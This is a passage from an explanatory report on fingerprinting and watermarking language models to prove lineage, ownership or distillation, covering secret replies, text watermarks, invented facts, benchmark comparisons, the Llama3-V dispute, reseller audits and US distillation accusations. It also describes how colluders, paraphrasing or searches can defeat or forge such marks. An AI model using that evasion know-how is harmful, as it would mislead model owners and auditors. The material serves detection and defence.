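Each test reveals the prompts to the operator, who can then block them, and a public dispute reveals them to everyone. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that an owner can use each pair only once. With 24,576 pairs, Alder could run 245 tests of 100 prompts each.

An owner may also want to know which customer leaked a model. If Alder gives each customer a copy of Heron with different pairs, the secret replies identify the copy. But three dishonest customers could pool their copies, send every prompt to all three and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. This would hide every fingerprint if no two copies shared a pair.

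The solution is to put each pair in a random selection of copies. Suppose Alder creates 2,048 pairs and gives each pair a 24.3% chance of going into each copy. Any three copies will then have about 29 pairs in common. Three customers who compare their copies can't detect these shared pairs, so their service will give the secret replies. Each time it does, Alder adds a point to every customer whose copy contains that pair. The three culprits each get about 29 points, while an innocent customer gets about seven.

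Nasery and colleagues simulated this collusion with 2,048 copies and several strategies for the dishonest customers. They identified at least one culprit almost every time once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy. The number of pairs required rises steeply as more customers collude, but so does the computation they need to run all their copies on every prompt.

### Turning a match into a claim of ownership

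Matching replies show that a model contains a secret, but they don't show who planted it. Birch could query Heron, write down ten odd replies and later claim to have planted them as a fingerprint.

Russinovich and colleagues prevent this by choosing the replies with a formula. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The formula uses a cryptographic hash function, which converts text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a text that gives a number chosen in advance.

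To find the reply to the first question, the owner hashes that question together with the full set of questions and the list of replies. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which gives the position of the reply in the list. The owner does the same for the other nine questions and fine-tunes the model to give the ten replies. Changing one word of one question changes all ten assignments, so Birch can't simply record Heron's existing replies and claim them as a fingerprint. The chance that ten existing replies all fit the formula is 1 in 256¹⁰, or about one in a trillion trillion.

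However, Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches out of ten. The table's last column shows that this is enough to rule out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate search. Birch could collect questions that Heron already answers with phrases from the list, arrange them in sets of ten, and hash one set after another until one produced two matches. Each set has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of doing so, so an ordinary laptop would find one almost immediately. If the rule required eight matches, Birch would have to try about 400 quadrillion sets.

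Alder can close this gap by committing to its fingerprint before release. It hashes the package of questions and replies and publishes the hash somewhere that records the date. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but when Alder later discloses the package, anyone can hash it again and confirm that it existed on that date. Birch can't do the same with a set it found by querying Heron, because its commitment would be dated after Heron's release.

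A model can also contain two genuine fingerprints. If Birch fine-tunes Alder's Heron into Wren and adds its own secret replies, both companies can show that Wren contains their fingerprint. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by checking the earliest public version of the model. Here that is Heron, which contains only Alder's fingerprint, so Alder has the earlier claim.

To make the fingerprint last, the researchers trained it with many different system prompts and with random tokens around the questions. They then fine-tuned a fingerprinted Llama 3 8B Instruct on medical conversations. Afterward, the owner would have needed at most 25 queries for a 99% chance of two matches, whichever of eight system-prompt settings the operator used. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the maximum was 270.

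Rewriting every reply with another model did more damage, leaving only two of ten matches. Russinovich and colleagues count this as a success because two matches meet their threshold. But if each match has a 20% chance of surviving, the owner would get at least two only 62% of the time.

### A watermark in every French reply

A fingerprint made of individual replies fails when the model no longer gives them. Gloaguen and colleagues instead spread the evidence across all the model's replies to one kind of prompt. In their main experiments, they trained models to watermark any reply to a prompt in French.

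The researchers used a "red-green" watermark. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are green and which are red, and the green ones are made slightly more probable. The watermark can't be detected from a single word, but a long text contains more green tokens than expected by chance. Normally the software that runs the model raises these probabilities, and a thief could replace that software. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model itself to imitate its own watermarked output in French and to keep its original behaviour in other languages.

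To check a suspect model, the owner sends it 1,000 French prompts, collects up to 200 tokens of each reply and counts the green tokens. Suppose half the tokens in unmarked text are green. If a damaged watermark raises this to 51%, one reply is too short to detect it, because the excess is only about 0.3 standard errors. Over 200,000 tokens, the same excess is about nine standard errors.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the share of five attempts in which the owner detected the fingerprint.

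| Change to the model or its replies | Hedgehog fingerprint | Plausible replies | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on French conversations | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Replies translated into Chinese and back | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Gloaguen and colleagues tried 30 changes on each of three models and detected the French watermark every time. The changes included an instruction to reply only in English and a paraphrasing model trained to remove red-green watermarks. Both weakened the signal in each reply, but 1,000 replies together still contained enough of it to detect the watermark.

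Average benchmark scores hardly changed, but French users get slightly distorted text. The method also depends on keeping the choice of language secret. An operator who discovered the language could block French prompts, but would lose French customers.

### Marking text as the model writes it

A watermark that does not change the model's weights replaces the random choice of each token with a choice that looks random but anyone with the secret key can reproduce. Aaronson and Kirchner proposed the method below, Gumbel-max sampling, in 2023.

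In Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026), in *Watermarking in vLLM*, the possible next words are "table", "mat" and "chair", with probabilities of 18%, 57% and 25%. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, added this kind of watermark in September 2026. Its software combines the secret key, the last four tokens and each candidate word to give that word a number R between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same ones. The software then picks the word with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. With some invented values of R, the choice looks like this:

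| Word | Probability (p) | R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| mat | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| chair | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

"Chair" wins, although "mat" is more than twice as probable, because its R is so high. After a different set of four tokens, the three words would get new numbers. Over many such choices, "mat" wins 57% of the time, "chair" 25% and "table" 18%, exactly as with ordinary sampling. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free because, unlike a red-green one, it favours no word on average. (vLLM does the calculation by adding −ln(−ln R) to the logarithm of each probability, which always gives the same winner.)

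A detector with the key checks a text by recalculating R for each token in it and adding up the values of −ln(1 − R). "Chair" contributes −ln(0.07), or 2.66. In text without the watermark, R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average contribution is 1. Watermarked text scores higher because the watermark tends to select tokens with a high R. If every choice were as uncertain as the one in the table, the average contribution would be about 1.75.

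Most choices are less open. After "the United States of", a model will write "America" whatever that word's R is, so the token carries no signal. Suppose watermarked text scores an average of 1.2 per token. An unmarked text of 100 tokens scores 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A watermarked one scores about 120, which gives a p-value of 0.03. With 400 tokens and a score of 480, the p-value falls below 1 in 10,000. Short answers and computer code are therefore hard to identify, and a bare founding date is nearly impossible to identify.

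### Detection rates in practice

With a single key, the method always gives the same reply to the same prompt. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, instead uses up to 64 sets of keys and picks one at random for each request. The detector has no record of which set the software used, so more variety makes the watermark harder to detect.

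TextOrca, Mistral's detector, gives more weight to the tokens that should carry more signal and returns a p-value that is never too low. In Mistral's tests, it detected 91–95% of watermarked 256-token replies from a model Mistral calls ML4, with the threshold set to flag at most 0.1% of unmarked texts. All the competing watermarks Mistral tested did worse at settings that reduced the variety of replies by the same amount.

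These rates don't carry over to other texts. In a test with five languages and a different model, TextSeal detected only 63% of replies at the same false positive rate. The replies in that test averaged about 150 tokens, so the detector had fewer tokens to examine in each one.

Changing one word can spoil the scores of the next four tokens as well as its own, because with vLLM's settings R depends on a token and the four before it. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 24% of the tokens (0.75⁵) keep their original score. OpenAI's watermark is similarly fragile. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports a detection rate of about 80% for unedited 200-token passages, with a false positive target of 1%.

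Copying marked text into a longer document weakens detection less, as long as the detector searches for marked stretches. Sander and colleagues put 400 marked tokens into human-written documents of up to 12,000 tokens and still got p-values below 1 in 10,000. A detector that scored the whole document failed on documents longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Companies now use such watermarks widely, partly because EU rules require machine-readable marking. Anthropic says that new Claude models will mark their text worldwide, but it offers detection only to eligible organisations. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that developers tightly control their keys and detectors.

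A detected watermark shows that someone generated the text with Alder's key. It may not identify the model, since Alder could use one key for several models.

### Whether a student inherits the watermark

A watermark can also leave a trace in a model trained on marked text. Sander and others called such watermarks "radioactive" in a 2024 paper, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

A student can learn even a distortion-free watermark, because such a watermark favours no word only when averaged over many keys or contexts. With one fixed key, the same four tokens always give the same values of R. In the example above, Heron would write "chair" whenever those four tokens came before the choice and the probabilities were the same. A student trained on millions of Heron's replies would see "chair" there far more than 25% of the time and could learn to prefer it. It would pick up thousands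 of small preferences like this one.

To look for them, Alder collects text from the student and scores it with Heron's key. The student's software samples at random, so the signal is weaker than in Heron's text, and Alder needs more text to detect it. Alder should also count each combination of four tokens and the token that follows only once. Otherwise, a stock phrase that happened to have a high R would add to the score every time the student used it.

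Sander and colleagues recently reported that TextSeal's signal passes to a student model through distillation, including when the student learns from the teacher's written reasoning. In related work from 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues used the French watermark to show that a model's weights can hold a watermark and keep it through further fine-tuning. However, they trained their models on the full watermarked probabilities, which contain much more information than the text a customer gets from an API.

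The strength of the trace probably depends on how consistently the owner uses the same key. TextSeal normally uses one of its two keys for 90% of tokens, so the student trains on text with fairly consistent preferences. With 64 sets of keys, one set might favour "chair" where another favoured "mat", and the preferences would partly cancel out. A watermark that preserves variety for users may therefore be worse at exposing distillation. Birch could also weaken the trace by paraphrasing Heron's replies before training on them.

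If Alder finds its watermark in Wren's text, ordinary similarity between models can't explain it. Alder chose the key at random, so a model with no exposure to Heron's marked text wouldn't be expected to favor the same words. But Birch might have collected that text from the web without knowing where it came from, so the watermark doesn't prove that Birch queried Heron.

Secret replies and text watermarks can therefore help distinguish lineage from distillation, which most tests of resemblance can't do. As with RAFP's prompts, a student trained on Heron's ordinary replies would probably not learn the secret ones. A copy of Heron's weights would keep the secret replies, but it wouldn't have learned a watermark that Alder's software added only during sampling. The French watermark is less useful here because a descendant inherits it with the weights, and a student trained on enough of Heron's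 French replies might learn it too.

### Planting invented facts

An owner can also watermark training data by adding false facts, as Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025. These facts resemble the fictitious entries in Rural's telephone directory. Checking for the watermark is a rare-fact test whose answers the owner made up.

Suppose Alder invents five museums and picks a founding year for each at random from a range of 100 years. It writes several articles about each museum and adds them to a collection of text it owns. Later it asks Wren when the museums opened. A model that wasn't trained on the articles has a 1% chance of getting each year right, so its chance of getting three or more right is about 1 in 100,000.

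That 1% is exact, unlike the 2% rate at which unrelated models share wrong answers in Li's test. Even if a model guesses 1900 for every museum it doesn't know, Alder's random choice has only a 1% chance of being 1900. Mistakes on the web, famous namesakes and errors in an answer key don't matter, because the museums exist only in Alder's articles. Alder could record the years in a dated commitment, as with secret replies, to show that it didn't choose them after seeing Wren's answers.

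The difficulty is getting the model to learn the facts. Models often fail to learn facts that few documents mention, so Alder would need many articles about each museum. It should vary their wording, because developers often remove duplicate text. A model that can't give the years may still have been trained on the articles without learning them.

A match shows that the invented facts reached Wren, but not how. If the articles were public, Birch could have copied them directly or found them on another website. If Alder had put them only in Heron's private training data, then probably the data leaked, Wren was built from Heron's weights, or Wren was distilled from replies in which Heron mentioned the museums. Distillation would be unlikely to pass the facts on unless someone had probed Heron for obscure knowledge, because few customers would ask about a museum that doesn't exist.

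## Choosing a test, and what tests settled in real disputes

The right test depends on which claim is in dispute. The first table pairs each kind of test with each of the five claims and gives a measured result where there is one. "No data" means no published study seems to have measured that pair.

| Claim | Rare facts | Output distributions | Secret replies | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
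| An API serves the model it names | Good: caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 checks | Good if the settings match: 7.3% error rate | Needs the owner's help; no data | Needs the owner's help; no data |
| One model's weights descend from another's | Weak for open questions (one of three known pairs), better for multiple choice on small models | Good with specially chosen prompts (87–96% of post-trained descendants), poor with general ones | Good if the replies survive | None, unless the owner trained the watermark into the weights |
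| One model learned from another's outputs | No data | Weak: a student moved towards its teacher, but some models with no such training were closer | No data | Promising: a trace passed to the student |
| A company owns the model | None | None | Supporting evidence, given a dated commitment | None |
| A model wrote a given text | None | Limited: a classifier picked the right one of six models 85% of the time | None | Good for longer texts: 91–95% of 256-token replies |

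The second table covers practical matters. Its output-distribution figure for merged models, which combine the weights of two or more models, is from *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight methods on the same set of models.

| | Rare facts | Output distributions | Secret replies | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text replies from both models | Text replies from both; some methods also need the source model's weights | Text replies from the suspect | The text and the secret key |
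| Must the owner act first? | No | No | Yes, before release | Yes, before generating the text |
| Queries to the suspect | 105–681 questions to check a service, 400 for lineage | 120–250 to check a service, 30,000 for lineage | 10–100, or up to 270 after fine-tuning | None, but a few hundred tokens of text |
| False positives | 0 of 44 genuine services; unknown for lineage | 7.3% for services, at most 1.5% for lineage | At most 0.34% if eight of ten replies must match | 0.1%, chosen by the tester |
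| Fine-tuning | One of three known pairs | 87–96% of descendants found | 77% of replies kept in one study; detected in 1 of 18 cases in another | Not in the weights |
| Quantization | No separate data | 81–98% of descendants found | Detected in 20–100% of attempts, depending on the kind of reply | Not in the weights |
| Merging | No data | Scores of 0.57–0.67, where 0.5 is guessing | 61% of replies kept | Not in the weights |
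| Distillation | No data | Did not identify the teacher | No data | Trace detected |

The figures come from different models and different definitions of success, so a small gap between two cells means little. The empty cells matter more, since nobody has published a measurement of whether a student model picks up its teacher's rare mistakes. People can also remove some fingerprints deliberately, as Xu and colleagues discuss in their survey, so a failure to match never rules a model out.

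### Several methods on the same models

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench from 149 versions of seven open-weight models, which have 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Other developers had fine-tuned, quantized, merged or distilled some versions, while other versions differ only in their instructions, sampling settings or access to documents. The researchers paired each version with 13 possible source models, making 1,937 pairs, and had each method judge whether the two models in a pair were related.

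The table shows five of the eight methods. HuRef and PDF compare weights. TRAP searches for prompts that make the source model give a particular reply, and the other two use general prompts. The third column gives the share of related pairs each method found when it wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs. The remaining columns give the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

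| Method | Uses | Found at 1% false positives | Fine-tuned | Quantized | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HuRef | Weights | 94% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Replies | 36% | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| LLMmap | Replies | 25% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TRAP | Replies | 23% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

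On fine-tuned models, LLMmap and Gao and colleagues' test did little better than a coin toss. Their overall accuracy was 84% and 89%, respectively, but most of the pairs are unrelated. If the 149 versions are spread evenly over the seven families, a program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time.

The black-box methods did especially badly when the source was a base model, one without instruction tuning. TRAP averaged about 0.84 for instruction-tuned sources and 0.59 for base models, and LLMmap fell from 0.74 to 0.51. Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. This is a serious weakness, because a startup passing off someone else's pretraining as its own would naturally start from the base model.

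Shao and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the source's weights. So a perfect score in the column for distilled models probably means that a method identified the model whose weights the student started from, not its teacher.

None of the eight methods uses rare facts or embedded fingerprints. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses the same benchmark to test ZeroPrint, which measures how much a model's replies change when the tester edits the prompt slightly. It compares ZeroPrint with four of the black-box methods from the first study, so it doesn't test rare facts or embedded fingerprints either.

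A smaller comparison in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) does include embedded fingerprints. On 48 descendants of six model families, three methods that need the weights identified the right family every time. Instructional Fingerprinting scored 52.1%, and the hash-based secret replies of Russinovich and colleagues scored 58.3%. These scores measure different things, because the first three methods only had to pick the closest of six families, while the other two had to draw out secret replies. The test by Russinovich and colleagues requires just two matches out of ten, so a model that still gave half its secret replies would usually pass.

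### The one comparison that includes rare facts

Fang and colleagues appear to be the only ones to have compared a rare-fact test with other methods on the same models. They were checking whether an API serves the model it names, so their results don't show how well rare facts reveal whether one model was derived from another.

They first ran each method on 16 genuine endpoints. They then tested five models under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and retrieved documents, as a reseller's product might use. This gave 30 tests of genuine models and 60 of substitutes.

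| Method | False alarms, first test | False alarms, varied conditions | Substitutes caught, varied conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare numerical facts | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 1 of 16 | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| IRIS (biases in random choices) | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |

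Gao and colleagues' test caught every substitute in the second experiment, but it also flagged nearly every genuine model, so failing the test was almost no evidence of substitution. New instructions change the distribution of replies even when the model stays the same. A tester who knew the reseller's settings could use them to collect reference replies, but resellers don't usually disclose their instructions.

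The comparison somewhat favours the rare-fact test, because Fang and colleagues designed it and had already screened its questions, but not those of the other methods, for consistent answers. Still, screening is a legitimate part of the method, and other methods could adopt it.

In September 2026 the researchers ran the test on 28 more genuine endpoints, with new questions and newer models, and again had no false alarms. Zero false alarms on 44 endpoints in total is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. That rate would be acceptable for a customer deciding whether to look further, but not for publicly accusing a reseller.

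### When the weights are available

When both models can be downloaded, it makes sense to compare their weights, because no black-box test comes close to the results above. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs up corresponding parts of two models' weight matrices, then measures how similar they are. (This is not the Zeng who tested edited multiple-choice questions.) The method correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including models that had been through extensive further training, and a comparison took under 30 seconds on one graphics card. With only 90 unrelated pairs tested, the true false positive rate could still be about 3%. Xu and Sheng record a model's internal activity while it reads harmful and harmless prompts, and use the average difference between the two, called a refusal vector, as the fingerprint. Unrelated models had similarities below 0.1, while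 quantized, fine-tuned and merged descendants scored 0.67 to 0.99 against their source. Pruned descendants, which had some of their weights removed, kept much less of the signal. A weight comparison should find no link between a teacher and a student trained from scratch, however much the student learned.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo characters

In 2024, a rare-knowledge test helped settle a dispute over a model's origin. The Llama3-V team had presented its model, which could interpret images, as its own work. In the Hugging Face discussion *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the user pzc163 pointed out that the model's code and configuration matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 except for formatting and variable names.

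The MiniCPM team investigated and replied in the same discussion. It had trained its model to read characters written on bamboo strips during China's Warring States period (475–221 BC), using scans it had labelled itself and not yet published. It gave 1,000 images of such characters to several models built on Llama 3. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer on 87% of them, and no other pair of models agreed on any.

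MiniCPM misread 236 characters and Llama3-V misread 194, including 182 that both misread. The team didn't report how often the two models gave the same wrong answer for those 182, but we can estimate this from the other figures. If all the figures describe the same 1,000 images, both models read 1,000 − 236 − 194 + 182 = 752 correctly. They gave the same answer for about 870, so about 118 of those shared answers must have been wrong. That gives a hallucination similarity of 118/182, or roughly 0.65.

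Even the correct answers were good evidence here, because Llama3-V could not have learned to read these characters from any public source. In principle, its developers could have shown MiniCPM thousands of pictures of bamboo strips and trained on its answers, but they would have had to find the pictures first, and they had no obvious reason to go to that trouble.

The weights gave more direct evidence. The MiniCPM team could run Llama3-V's published weights with MiniCPM's code and configuration file after renaming the parameters. A copy of MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights also gave almost the same results on the characters as Llama3-V.

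All this came from the injured party, but the team uploaded the disputed weights so that others could check it. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that two of Llama3-V's developers apologised on 3 June 2024 and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers.

The tests established lineage but couldn't establish that the use was improper, because that depended on MiniCPM's licence and the missing credit. MiniCPM-Llama3-V was itself built on Meta's Llama 3, so lineage alone would not have made either team the sole owner of its model.

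### What the reseller audits established

Zhang and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They audited only three of the 17, testing eight models from each. LLMmap matched 11 of these 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

Seven of the 11 endpoints matched a different model from the same developer, and four matched another company's model. Among the seven, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A reseller has no obvious reason to supply a larger, more expensive model than the customer paid for, so these two matches may be LLMmap's mistakes.

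The number of false failures to expect is uncertain. In a trial with three genuine endpoints and three substitutes, Zhang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3%, which would produce about one false failure among 24 honest endpoints. The rate Fang and colleagues found for LLMmap, 5 in 16, would produce seven or eight. The lower rate is probably more accurate for this audit, because all eight official endpoints matched themselves. Even so, one failed match is not enough to conclude that an endpoint is serving a substitute model.

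The strongest individual case is an endpoint sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap matched it to DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without a reasoning stage. Gao and colleagues' test found that its replies differed from the official ones, and it scored 39 percentage points lower on a mathematics competition. The three results are consistent with each other, but the reseller may only have switched reasoning off.

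LLMmap matched the GPT-5 endpoints of two resellers to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but their mathematics scores were only 2 to 8 points below the official one. A model with 9 billion parameters is unlikely to score that close to GPT-5. LLMmap can only return the nearest model on its list, and the model actually served may not have been on it. The evidence that these endpoints differed from the official GPT-5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they served GLM-4-9B.

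A correct match also doesn't guarantee that a reseller's version performs as well as the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API. The resellers may well have been serving the right model, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that they had cut its reasoning to save money.

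Fang and colleagues also used their rare-fact test to audit resellers. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six platforms, though two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the flagged endpoints were sold as Claude models, while those sold as GPT-5.4 passed on all six platforms.

Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive one on one. Because the same companies sold both versions, this suggests a link between low prices and model substitution. However, Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, so paying more doesn't guarantee getting the real model.

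Both audits found that some services did not reproduce the model they advertised. This does not establish fraud, because a black-box test cannot show what the reseller knew or intended.

### The American accusations of distillation

The US government has made its accusations without publishing a comparison of models that outsiders could check. In April 2026, a White House memo accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

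The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, partly through resellers that hid who was querying the models. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o.

The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models, dates and skills, but don't include the account records, prompts or test results behind them. The agencies may well have good reasons to keep these secret, but readers have to take the attribution on trust, and China's government disputes it.

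Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The original V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in early 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the distillation dates are wrong. This doesn't refute the accusation, but published evidence would help to sort out such errors.

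If the agencies have traffic records that link accounts to these companies, the records could show that the companies collected the replies. That would probably be enough to establish a breach of the American developers' terms. Proving that a company trained a particular model on those replies would also require evidence from inside the company or a trace in the model.

Published fingerprints don't supply that trace. In Li's results, GPT-5 shared wrong answers at a higher rate with models from xAI and Anthropic than with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The advisory accuses neither xAI nor Anthropic, so the wrong answers GPT-5 shared with Kimi K2.6 don't by themselves support the accusation.

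### A fingerprint of the hardware

In November 2026 another investigation of Chinese models, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, used "fingerprint" in a different sense, for signs of the chips a model was trained on. It reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had probably been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't legally import without an American licence.

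A training run's random starting weights depend on its seed and on how the chip divides work among its cores. Traces of those weights survive in the finished model, so the investigators searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and work division for starting weights that matched the traces. With that many attempts, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above average, but the best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

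This is strong evidence about the chips that generated the starting weights. Unemployment Labs infers that the same chips did the training, which is likely but not certain. The findings don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules.

Hardware traces can't show whether a model was distilled from Claude, because a model trained from scratch on Claude's replies would carry the same traces as one trained on other data with the same hardware. They do provide slight evidence about lineage. If Kimi K3's weights still contain traces of random values generated on a Blackwell chip, they probably didn't begin as a copy of a model initialized on older hardware.

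Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests that it may be K3 with more post-training. But a developer could reuse a seed for a new run, so a shared seed is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two models' weights.

### Where an API buyer should start

Customers should buy from the model's developer if they can. Those who have to use a reseller should first find out who runs it. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not disclose their identities, and four have since closed.

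The customer should then buy a little access to the official API, test it against itself to see how much its answers vary, and run a rare-fact test on both services in the same week. Fang and colleagues spent about $7 generating questions for six leading models. Each audit then cost at most $0.24 for the models in their first experiment and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Asking for random numbers instead is also cheap, but the results are more sensitive to the reseller's settings.

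Next, the customer should run some of their own work through both services, since the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash passed its identity check but failed at medical tasks. If either comparison shows a clear difference, they should repeat it on another day with new questions. If the difference persists, they can fairly say that the service doesn't match the official model, but they can name the substitute only if the service closely matches a specific alternative.

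Finally, they should keep checking. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test prompts into ordinary traffic every day or every few thousand requests. A reseller may also divert only some requests to another model. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected this 95% of the time only when they used two rounds of questions and the reseller sent 15–34% of requests to a budget model or 22–55% to one of similar quality.

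### Where the owner of an open-weight model should start

Suppose Alder has released the weights of its model Heron under a licence and thinks Birch's model Wren breaks the terms. Alder should check the licence first, because if it lets anyone modify and sell Heron without credit, proving that Wren was derived from Heron would not show a breach.

If Birch has published Wren's weights, Alder should save a copy immediately, because Llama3-V's page disappeared soon after the first complaints. Alder should then compare the configuration files and tokenizers and run a weight test. The comparison needs to include any common ancestor. If both companies built on Llama 3, their models will be related even if Birch never used Heron, so Alder has to show that Wren shares something with Heron that Llama 3 lacks.

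If Wren is available only through an API, Alder should first test it for any secret replies embedded in Heron. If Alder embedded none, its best option is to search for prompts that Heron's descendants should answer in the same unusual way, and check that unrelated models don't. Rare facts can add support, especially if Heron learned some from data that Alder never published. Before going public, Alder should ask someone independent to repeat the test, and should use release dates to establish which model came first.

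### Where a developer who suspects distillation should start

A developer in this position should check its own records before examining the suspect model. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also advise exchanging information with cloud providers and resellers, because the companies they accuse spread their requests over many routes.

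If Alder finds suspicious accounts, it should keep their prompts and its replies. It can later check whether Wren resembles Heron more on those prompts than on similar ones that nobody sent. This would be a better test than overall resemblance, since shared web data should increase the resemblance about equally on both sets of prompts. Nobody seems to have tried it in a published dispute.

If Alder had watermarked its replies, it should also check Wren's text for the watermark. A positive result would be the best behavioural evidence available that Wren learned from Heron's text, and the account records would then help show how Birch got that text.

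The agencies also suggest subtly changing the replies sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Alder should be careful with this, because an honest customer whose heavy use looks suspicious would get worse answers without knowing why.
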